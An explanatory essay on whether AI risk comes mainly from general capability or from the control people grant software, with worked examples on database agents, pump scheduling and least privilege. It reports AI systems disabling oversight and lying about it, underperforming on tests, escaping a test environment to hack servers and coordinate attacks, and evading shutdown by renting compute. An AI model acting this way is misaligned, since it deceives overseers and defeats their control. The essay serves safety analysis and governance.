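# General-purpose and narrow AI systems in control of computers and infrastructure: where the risk lies

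## What general-purpose AI, narrow AI and system control mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising images, writing text or choosing a route through traffic. AI systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do and in how much they can change in the world without a person's help. A chatbot can discuss medicine, tax and poetry, but it only produces text for somebody to read. A driver-assistance system that can do little besides keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance steers and brakes a two-tonne vehicle.

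Researchers, companies and governments disagree about where the main safety risk from AI lies. Some think it comes chiefly from general capability, meaning skill across many tasks. Others think it comes from the control that people give software over computers, vehicles, markets and power plants, which even a simple program can have. Still others think the danger begins when a system has both. The harms in question range from a deleted file to catastrophes that kill large numbers of people, and the dispute affects which systems regulators inspect. People disagree partly because they use the terms loosely.

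### General-purpose and narrow AI

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks and do not specialise in one function or domain. Narrow AI does one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. These definitions have some international standing, as they come from the second edition of a review of the evidence on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

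The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) classes a model that can do many things as general-purpose even after someone adapts it to a narrower job, and classes any system that runs on such a model as general-purpose too. A customer-service bot that answers only questions about lost parcels is therefore general-purpose AI if it runs on a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and can write, translate or program.

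The line between general-purpose and narrow AI is not sharp. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. They also count image generators as general-purpose. Morris and colleagues classify image generation and protein-structure prediction as narrow, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to any two-way split and grade generality from 0 to 5. A level 1 system masters a single task and cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. Level 2 covers a family of similar tasks, level 3 several domains that draw on different abilities, level 4 most domains of human cognitive work, and level 5 all of them.

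Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at the top of such a scale. The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The standard for general-purpose AI is much lower, and Bengio noted that several systems already met it. Someone can therefore worry about general-purpose AI without believing that AGI is near.

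Generative AI is defined by its output, which is new text, images or sound that reflects patterns in the model's training data. People often confuse it with general-purpose AI because chatbots are both. A program that reads text aloud in one synthetic voice is generative but narrow. A general-purpose model for robots takes in camera images and written instructions and returns motor commands, which few people would call generated content.

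A model is also distinct from the system around it. The model is the trained mathematical core, and the system adds whatever makes that core usable. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Different people are often in charge of each layer. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues distinguish three roles in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI. The model developer broadly sets what the model can do, the system deployer connects it to tools and gives it an interface, and the user sets it a goal. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise assigns the choice of channels, tools and permissions to the deployment team. A model's developer may therefore have little control over what the model operates.

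### How software comes to control something

System control is the power to change the state of a computer, machine or physical process without a person carrying out each change. The term "loss of control" refers to people's control over AI, which they lose when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

The older way to control a system is a loop of sensor, calculation and actuator (the part that moves something). Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. A radar measures the gap, and a calculation compares it with the gap the driver wants, which is 60 metres at a speed of 30 metres per second and a following time of two seconds. If the radar reads 45 metres, a very simple controller might multiply the 15-metre shortfall by a fixed factor of 0.1 per second squared and call for a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared.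 The brakes slow the car, the gap widens, and the loop repeats many times a second. AI may do part of the work, for instance when a trained network picks out the car ahead in a camera image, but the loop can also work without AI, as it does in a thermostat.

An AI system cannot control a process without an actuator, a device that acts on that process. For example, a model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand produces a number on an engineer's screen. The grid company could later feed that number directly into the software that starts and stops generators, which is part of its operational technology (the hardware and software that monitor and run physical processes). The forecast would then help control the grid, even though the model had not changed.

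AI agents take a newer route. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal by using tools, and a tool is a function that the system can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a payment service. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle in Codex, the company's coding agent. Agents of this kind work roughly as follows:

1. A program around the model sends it the user's request and a description of the available tools.
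2. The model returns text. This may be a message for the user, or it may be a tool call, which is a request in a set format to run a command or open a file.
3. The surrounding program carries out the tool call. It normally does so with the rights of some user's account, so the computer treats the command much as if that user had typed it.
4. The program adds the result, or the error message, to the model's input and queries the model again.

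The cycle repeats until the model stops producing tool calls and writes a message to the user. That message may be the least important output. OpenAI points out that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine.

The model only produces text, which the surrounding program turns into changes using its account. Without the tools, the same model is a chatbot. The cruise controller in the example can output only one number, a rate of acceleration, while a model with access to a command line can output any command, in any order.

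An agent's tools therefore determine what it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. The paper also separated tools for one constrained purpose, such as sending a cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as operating a whole computer by mouse clicks. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, as measured by downloads, mainly because of general tools for operating a browser or computer. This suggests that agents are gaining more control, although downloads show what developers installed and not how often agents called a tool.

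### Affordances, permissions and least privilege

Two further terms, affordance and permission, describe how much control an agent has. An affordance is a resource or channel through which an AI system could affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) illustrates the difference with a social media site. A system may be able to reach the site and read posts but lack permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no access to the site, so it cannot use the permission. Some permissions are so broad that they include others. The *Playbook* warns that a system with permission to execute any code on a machine can do many things there without its user's knowledge.

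The usual advice is to follow least privilege, an old principle of computer security, which is to give a user or program only the access its task needs. Limiting what a system can do also makes it less useful.

Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to tidy its customer database. The agent has one affordance, a connection to the database, and at first it works through an account with read-only rights. The model's first tool calls list the tables and count the rows. The results show 4,000 duplicate customer records and a table called "orders_old" that looks abandoned. The next tool call is a command to delete both. The surrounding program submits it, but the database software returns an error and leaves the data unchanged because the account can't delete anything. After receiving the error, the model writes a report on the duplicates and a script that an employee could check and run.

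Now the shop gives the agent an administrator account and makes the same request. The model, prompt, plan and command are the same, but this time the command succeeds. It deletes the duplicates and also "orders_old", which the shop's accountant needed for the annual tax return. The agent then reports that the database is tidy. Whether the shop can recover depends on its backups and on whether the administrator account could delete those too. The example is invented, but Stein reports that agents in real use have deleted live databases by mistake.

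Least privilege would put the agent somewhere between these accounts, allowing it to merge records in the customer table but not to remove tables. An instruction in the prompt not to delete anything works only if the model follows it, whereas the database software applies an account's limits to every command the model writes. An agent with read-only access can still do harm if it can also send email, for example by sending customers' addresses to an outsider.

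### Two scales

Generality and control are separate scales, and it is hard to predict a system's place on one from its place on the other. The four systems below are typical cases.

| System | Generality | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | High: conversation, translation, programming, advice | Almost none: a person must act on the text |
| Driver-assistance system | Low: a few closely related driving tasks | High within one car, while the driver supervises |
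| Grid-forecasting model | Low: one kind of prediction | None until someone connects its output to other software |
| Coding agent | High: the same kind of model as the chatbot | Anything from one folder to a company's servers, depending on its account |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attempted a finer measurement. Their nearest equivalent to control is "efficacy", which combines how much a system can alter its environment with whether that environment is simulated, mediated (the system affects the world only through people who act on its output) or physical. A system with minor impact scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 in a mediated one and 3 in a physical one. Each step up in impact adds a point, to a maximum of 5 for comprehensive control of something physical, such as critical infrastructure. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scored 1 for generality and 1 for efficacy. ChatGPT-3.5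 scored 3 and 2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, an early model that could operate a computer, scored 3 and 3. Waymo's driverless car scored 2 and 4, so it had the most power over its surroundings of the four systems but was narrower than both language models.

The scores are rough, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their matrix a heuristic. It handles computers awkwardly. An agent that deletes a file needs no human intermediary, so its environment is not really mediated, but it moves nothing physical either. Efficacy also includes influence over what people think and decide, which is why a chatbot scores 2. System control excludes that influence. The more useful lesson may be that the same underlying model can have a very different profile once someone changes its tools or surroundings.

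The scales are somewhat connected. Shavit and colleagues treat the ability to act as an agent as conceptually distinct from generality, but say that gains in generality or performance may make agency possible in settings where it was not before. A model that could not write a working command could do little with an administrator account.

The phrase "narrow system with control" covers two different things. Cruise control is a narrow system with no abilities beyond the one it uses. An agent that only matches invoices to payments is narrow in its deployment, but today's agents, as Stein describes them, are large language models with tools attached, and the same model could also write software or compose a persuasive letter. By Bengio's rule it is still general-purpose AI. Its deployment stays narrow only as long as its instructions, tools and permissions keep it that way. Most agents that operate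 computers are general-purpose models deployed narrowly in this way. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools in Stein's collection and 90% of downloads, so the most common use is a specialised job done by a general-purpose model.

The shop's owner could replace the model in the database agent with a less capable one and leave it the administrator account, or could install the most capable model on the market with read-only rights. People would disagree about which arrangement is safer, depending on whether they think the risk comes from general capability, granted control or the combination of the two. They would also disagree about whether the answer would be the same if the database belonged to a power company.

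## The view that general capability is the main source of risk

People who think the risk comes mainly from general capability would give the shop's database, and certainly the power company's, to the less capable model. They accept that an administrator account is dangerous, but think an account's limits protect less and less as the model using it gets better at planning, writing code and persuading people. Discussion of AI safety often takes this view to its extreme and focuses on AGI. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, notes this focus and objects to it.

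### From generality to danger in four steps

In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo explains that a system working in a narrow domain can memorise rules of thumb. A system that has to work for weeks on end, in many environments or from very little data needs more than that, because it keeps meeting situations that no rule covers. Being able to handle those situations makes the system useful, but it also means that its designers cannot list in advance the routes it may take to a goal.

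Suppose a company wants to cut the electricity bill of a cold store. A narrow controller can set the temperature anywhere between −25 and −18 degrees, and an engineer can list everything it might do. A general-purpose agent with email and a web browser could also switch suppliers, move deliveries to cheaper hours or send the supplier false meter readings. It could send the false readings even if nobody at the company had thought of doing so. Bengio and colleagues describe small laboratory cases of this kind, in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

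Proponents also argue that a skilled model can gain access nobody granted it. Like a human hacker, a model that is good at planning and hacking can use a computer without permission by finding a flaw in its software, stealing a password or talking an employee into helping. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes how an AI system could contact a company that rents out computing power and find a way to run there. The developer could then no longer switch it off, because the system would be paying for its own service or running unnoticed at somebody else's expense.

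A sceptical forum essay, *Loss of control of AI*, compares even an AI with general intelligence to a brain in a jar, since something still has to turn its thoughts into actions. That is true of a chatbot without tools, but an agent can already act, and how far it can reach depends partly on its skill. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. They still needed some initial access, so skill seems to widen access rather than create it.

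Copying then multiplies the damage, because one model can run in thousands of settings at once and any flaw in it is present in all of them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that a model's capabilities are fixed in training and that every system running on the model inherits them, although no single application reveals them. A bank, a hospital and a power company could each test their own assistant carefully and all miss the same fault. Bengio and colleagues also expect agents that share a base model to show correlated failures, but found little evidence of this in deployed systems.

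Ordinary software can fail everywhere at once too. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals around the world, according to Gulf News. General-purpose AI differs because copies of one model can do quite different jobs and cooperate with each other. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that about 1,200 of the agents in the July incident exchanged messages on a shared board, and 700 of them then coordinated an attack.

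The last part of the argument is that a narrow system can cause harm only through the actuators it controls. A faulty cruise controller can cause a crash, but it can't take money from the driver's bank account. The same limit applies when a narrow system goes wrong by pursuing the wrong goal, as sometimes happens. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The mistake was harmless because the agent could only move around the game.

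This part of the argument is less reassuring when the actuators are powerful. A narrow program that opens the gates of a dam could flood a town while doing only what it was built to do. A defender of the general-capability view can answer that the limits of a narrow system are at least known. Engineers can see what the gates can do and fit a mechanical stop that no software can override, whereas nobody can block every route that a general system might find. The argument therefore shows that narrow systems are more predictable than general ones, but it doesn't show that they are safe.

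### What would produce a loss of control

Loss of control is the harm for which generality seems to matter most. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They set out three conditions for it. The systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as deceiving overseers, carrying out long plans and copying themselves to other machines. They must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, either because somebody directs them to or because training has left them misaligned, meaning that they tend to behave in ways people didn't intend. And people must deploy them where they have, or can gain, the opportunity to do harm, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and on the AI's affordances and permissions.

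Capability is only one of these conditions, and Bengio and colleagues don't rank them. But their evidence suggests that capability affects the other two. More capable systems seem more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them, which can strengthen unwanted behaviour. They are also better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. An evaluator could therefore miss a harmful propensity. If hacking skill also gives systems more access, greater capability makes all three conditions easier to meet. This is probably the best reason for calling capability the main source of risk.

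Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for a loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to obtain cloud computing. But this evidence dates from before December 2025, when the length of task that agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. They also note that experts disagree about whether outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible.

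Schwab and colleagues draw a firmer line between general-purpose and narrow AI. They studied how 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, including the European Union, govern general-purpose AI. They list help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and resistance to correction or shutdown among the "risks that narrow and task-specific systems do not carry". This distinction matters for law because a regulator who inspects one application at a time may never see a capability that belongs to the underlying model. Schwab and colleagues assume the distinction and do not test it. A program that can only forecast demand has no way to stop an engineer from closing it, so their claim is easy to accept for resistance to shutdown, but it is harder to accept for weapons.

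### Amodei's forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a date for the danger and argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The essay drew immediate press coverage, including Berkowitz's *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (12 September 2026).

Amodei gives two reasons. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The other is the July incident, in which the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" could seize the whole internet by building a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers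 that carry out an attacker's commands. Amodei puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects it to grow if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

The forecast is about what a swarm could do, rather than what one will do. It covers March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge. The reasoning is a clear example of the general-capability view, because Amodei assumes that misalignment stays at its present level while capability rises, and concludes that this could lead to catastrophe even if nobody gives the agents more access. Amodei also thinks that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant cyberattacks.

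The remedies proposed under this view also focus on the most capable models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of frontier development. These rules would apply to the companies that build the most advanced models and would not cover a utility that connects a modest model to its pumps.

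Several experts told reporters that the forecast was far-fetched or that the July incident proved less than it seemed to. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a test environment with extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the hack a case of negligence. Both explained how the agents got out, but not what more capable agents would do afterwards.

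John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected more directly that the most capable models need massive data centres, so a model shut down in one place could not simply reappear in another. This is a strong argument against the scenario in which a model copies itself across the internet, but a weaker one against a botnet, because the hijacked machines would need only a small malicious program and could receive instructions from a model in a single data centre. Much would then depend on how quickly somebody found that model and cut it off. Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, and acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

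### Whether ordinary safeguards can handle narrow AI

If general capability is the main danger, then narrow AI should be manageable even when it runs important systems. Ngo made this case in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, a forum post from January 2021. Societies may come to depend so heavily on the internet or the electrical grid that a failure would be a global catastrophe. It may also be most efficient for a single AI system to run such a service, in which case one bug or virus could cause havoc. Ngo considered this "a fairly predictable problem that normal mechanisms will handle", especially because people widely mistrust AI and doubt its robustness. Elsewhere in the post, Ngo mentioned that governments already regulate finance and healthcare heavily to prevent much smaller risks.

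One reader replied that Ngo might be neglecting people who use AI to seize control of such services, for instance by manipulating stock markets. The reader, who admitted to knowing nothing about markets, cited the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Regulators wrote new rules afterwards, but another flash crash followed in August 2015, in which the prices of many exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like shares) diverged from the value of their holdings.

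The example supports both sides. Regulators had a clear warning and five years to prepare but still failed to prevent a second crash, so "normal mechanisms" worked less well than Ngo's argument requires. But both crashes were brief, and neither came close to the global catastrophe Ngo was discussing. Ngo's reliance on mistrust has become less convincing because developers have since given agents more and more tools for taking action, as Stein found, although those tools mostly operate browsers and computers, not power grids.

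Ngo's post also discussed a slower kind of catastrophe that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had described earlier. In that scenario, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. Ngo doubted that narrow systems could cause this. To hide its failures, a police AI would have to suppress surveys and overcome objections from people determined to find out, and Ngo expected this to take reasoning about as general as a human's.

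Christiano replied in the comments that the scenario had never depended on whether the systems were narrow, and agreed that they would understand the world in detail. Ngo then withdrew the section from one version of the post. The exchange moved closer to the general-capability view, since the systems that worried Christiano were not narrow in the usual sense. However, Ngo's post lists misuse, war between great powers and totalitarian government among the ways narrow AI could contribute to disaster.

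### Whether "general" is precise enough

Critics of the general-capability view often point out that nobody can say exactly what "general" means. Transformer observes that without an agreed definition of AGI, it is easy to dismiss safety concerns by saying the field cannot define what it is worried about. General-purpose AI is a less demanding category but is also hard to define, as the disagreement over how to class protein-structure models shows. The EU's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", which is close to circular. Schwab and colleagues found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in their sample do not define general-purpose AI, and that definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where precision matters least.

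The four-step argument doesn't require a sharp boundary, though, because it depends only on the claim that systems become harder to predict and contain as they become more general. People can compare how general systems are without agreeing on a cut-off, just as they can compare heights without agreeing on who counts as tall. Ngo's account provides some measures of generality, including how many examples a system needs to learn a new task and how long it can work coherently.

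A law needs a cut-off, but it can use a substitute for generality. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 calculations to train it. That threshold is easy to apply, but it measures computation rather than generality, so a specialised model could exceed it and an efficient general-purpose one could fall below it. The objection is therefore much stronger against the idea that danger starts when AI becomes "general" than against the idea that danger rises with generality.

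### Whether one dangerous skill is enough

The other main objection is that a system can cause disaster without breadth if it is very good at something dangerous. Transformer argues that an expert with bad intentions could develop a new biological weapon using only a model with powerful biological capabilities, and that damaging cyberattacks do not require AGI either. It predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in the rest. The history of AI gives some support to this objection. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* notes that several grand challenges in AI, including chess, were solved by systems far less general than people had expected to need.

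There is also direct evidence that narrow AI tools can be misused. Bengio and colleagues describe a chemistry tool designed to make molecules less toxic, which researchers made trivial changes to so that it made them more toxic. In one study of the best-performing biological AI tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological tools. Some of these tools are adaptable enough to count as general-purpose AI under Bengio's definition, but others are not. Schwab and colleagues cite the review by Bengio and colleagues to support their claim that narrow systems do not carry such risks, but the review does not support that claim for weapons.

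Defenders of the general-capability view can reply that designing a toxin is only one step towards a weapon. Someone must still obtain materials, then make, test and deliver the substance, and many AI-generated designs fail in the laboratory. A narrow tool therefore mainly helps people who already have most of the skills. A general-purpose model can help with many of the steps and with the practical knowledge that usually comes from laboratory experience. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Bengio and colleagues also report that general-purpose agents can now operate specialised biological tools for people who could not use them unaided, although there is little research on how much this adds to the risk.

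Tests of whether such help brings novices closer to a weapon have given mixed results. In one recent study, models without safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models.

A skilled attacker might therefore need only a narrow tool, while an unskilled one would gain much more from a general-purpose model. In a loss of control, there is no human attacker to supply the missing skills, so the system itself would have to deceive, plan and gain access. For this reason, Transformer lists loss of control among the risks that do depend on AGI.

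## The view that granted control is the main source of risk

A loss of control requires access, which people can withhold. Developers can't easily remove a model's skill at planning or deception, but a company can decide whether to give the model a password. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, Ramarao Kanneganti, chief technology officer of Aganitha AI, says the crucial distinction is "between giving an agent information and giving it authority". An AI system that analyses a bank transaction is different from one that can authorise a transfer, even if both run on the same model. People who hold this view would let the online shop install the most capable model on the market with read-only rights, but would worry about a mediocre model with an administrator account.

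### Power and intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the view its best-known form in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while remaining tools. They consider intelligence too poorly defined to place on a single scale, and argue that the right thing to measure is power, the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

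Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about AI as a causal chain in which rising capability may give AI systems more and more power, and enough power may lead to a loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so anyone who wants to prevent a loss of control has to stop either capability from leading to power or power from leading to loss of control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) tend to doubt that people can keep such a system from gaining power. They therefore try to align it, so that it does no harm once it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

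One reason given for this view is that alignment is a weak barrier when the harm in an action depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or phishing, because only the attacker's own software contains the whole plan. A developer could give the model far more information about each user, but that would violate the principle of least privilege and expose private data to theft. The argument applies well to misuse but less to a system that pursues the wrong goal on its own, because missing context isn't the cause of that problem.

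Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies partly on how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. This process would miss a system that behaves well only during testing, and current models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it.

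In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI system, so a system can't overcome them just by improving its own design. For example, a bank's rule that two employees must sign every large transfer still applies after the payment software gets a better model. This is the main disagreement with Amodei's forecast, in which the danger grows as capability rises, even though access stays the same.

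### The engineering means

Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from either trusting the model's training or having a person approve every action, the two options often presented in discussions of control. They treat these as opposite extremes. A person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day starts approving them without checking, and a company that does check each one may lose business to a less careful rival.

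People who hold this view prefer methods that engineers already use on other systems. Least privilege limits a system's access before anything goes wrong. A circuit breaker stops operations automatically when a measurement passes a preset threshold. US stock exchanges use one to halt trading when prices fall too far. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, for instance by switching to a fixed rule. Reversible actions let a person undo a mistake that the other methods didn't prevent. For example, an agent that keeps deleted files in a folder for 30 days does less lasting damage than one that erases them immediately.

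None of these methods requires anyone to know why the system went wrong, which makes them very appealing when nobody fully understands the model. They also suit processes that are too fast for people. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in a nuclear reactor, automated tools with a tightly limited scope handle the high-speed parts while people keep control of the whole.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

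Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, turned the same idea into a procedure in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They think a framework based on capabilities would be ideal but that nobody can apply one yet. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. There is also no accepted way to add up several moderate capabilities. But the organisation that deploys a system can find out where it will run, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do there.

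A hypothetical water utility wants AI to schedule the pumps that lift treated water to a hilltop reservoir. The reservoir holds 12,000 cubic metres, and the town uses an average of 500 an hour. Electricity is cheap at night, so a good schedule runs the pumps mostly at night.

1. **Deployment context** is the combination of what the system is for and where it runs. Stix and colleagues contrast a military system that transliterates archive documents with one that takes part in targeting. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and if features such as complexity or limited time to respond make it likely to escalate. Their list includes critical infrastructure, military uses and AI research itself, and they would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. Pump scheduling belongs on the list, although a full reservoir gives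 engineers about 24 hours to respond. The utility also has to trace failures beyond its own equipment. An empty reservoir could leave a hospital and the fire hydrants without water, and low pressure can let contaminated groundwater into the pipes.

2. **Affordances** come next. For each one, the utility asks whether the task requires it and then lists every action it would make possible. The scheduler needs reservoir levels, a demand forecast, electricity prices and a way to start and stop pumps. It doesn't need email, the equipment that doses chlorine or a general internet connection, since prices can arrive over a one-way link. The pump connection alone would let it empty the reservoir, make it overflow or wear out the motors by starting them every few minutes.

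3. **Permissions** narrow what the remaining affordances allow. The utility could have an operator approve every schedule, but after months of sensible schedules the operator would probably stop reading them. It could instead let the scheduler command the pumps directly and program the pump controller to reject any command that would take the reservoir below 30% or above 95%. The scheduler must have no means of editing those limits. Stix and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might manipulate poorly informed staff into widening its permissions, so a second engineer with independent data should check any change.

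The utility also needs a fail-safe other than switching everything off, which would eventually leave the town without water. If no valid schedule arrives, the controller should go back to a simple rule, such as starting the pumps when the reservoir falls to 40% and stopping them at 90%. A separate level switch could act as a circuit breaker, disconnecting the scheduler and starting the pumps at 30%.

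With all this in place, the choice of model matters much less. The utility could replace a small optimisation program with a far more capable general-purpose model, and the worst schedule either could impose would be about the same. This holds only as long as the model has no way to act except through the pump connection.

### Three degrees of loss of control

Estimates of how bad a failure could become depend on what people count as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They used those 12 to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

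| Degree | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | An agent asked only to find the cheapest product buys it |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible | An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and recovery is slow |
| Strict loss of control | Maximum harm, impossible to contain | Human extinction |

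Stix and colleagues set the border between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a threshold that US agencies set in 2011 for national-level cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Because none fell below the border, they concluded that "loss of control" shouldn't include incidents like those of 2025, such as an agent deleting a company's database against instructions.

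Stix and colleagues meant to measure both severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but they used the same economic estimate for both. This weakness matters for infrastructure because a short disaster and a long one get the same rating if they cost the same. Contaminated water could also kill dozens of people in one town and still be classed as a deviation because it cost less than $1.4 billion.

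Other classifications draw the lines differently. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides catastrophic cases by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which is close to the border between bounded and strict. For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher recommends investing now in restricting what an AI system could attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs instead of damage. Level 0 means no warning signs, Level 1 means they appear only in research or controlled evaluations, and Level 2 means there are isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same sign. In August 2026, the institute placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. An incident that does little damage can therefore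 count as a deviation and still be a serious warning.

### Accidents without bad goals

If access is the main danger, an AI system could cause a disaster without having harmful goals. Stix and colleagues call it a "state of vulnerability" when a system has, or could obtain, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control, so that only a trigger is missing. The trigger might be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, in which the system stops working as intended although its goals are sound. For example, when users asked early GPT models about one very rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute".

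Suppose the clocks go back one autumn night, so the hour from one to two occurs twice. Nobody has tested the pump scheduler on such a night, and it leaves every pump off. Better alignment would not have prevented this. If the reservoir is 80% full and nobody notices, the separate level switch starts the pumps after 12 hours, with 3,600 cubic metres left. Without the switch, the reservoir is empty after about 19 hours.

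Stix and colleagues conclude that solving alignment would not be enough. Once society is in a state of vulnerability, they argue, "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and some malfunction will probably cause a loss of control eventually. If each deployment independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous malfunction each year, a single deployment has about a 10% chance of at least one disaster in a century (1 − 0.999^100), while 1,000 deployments together have about a 63% chance in a single year (1 − 0.999^1000). The argument is therefore much stronger if powerful access becomes common. It is also more convincing for bounded harm than for strict loss of control. A malfunction can easily stop pumps, but it is harder to see how it could keep people from restarting them without the sort of planning that the general-capability view is about.

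Safety engineers recognised long before this that accidents can happen without any part breaking. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a problem of control, and that accidents happen when the constraints on a system's behaviour, such as a minimum reservoir level, are not adequately enforced. The controllers include software, operators, managers and regulators. Each acts on a model of the process and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. A system can fail even when every part works as specified, as probably happened in 1999, when the software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander registered the jolt of its unfolding legs as a landing and cut the engines.

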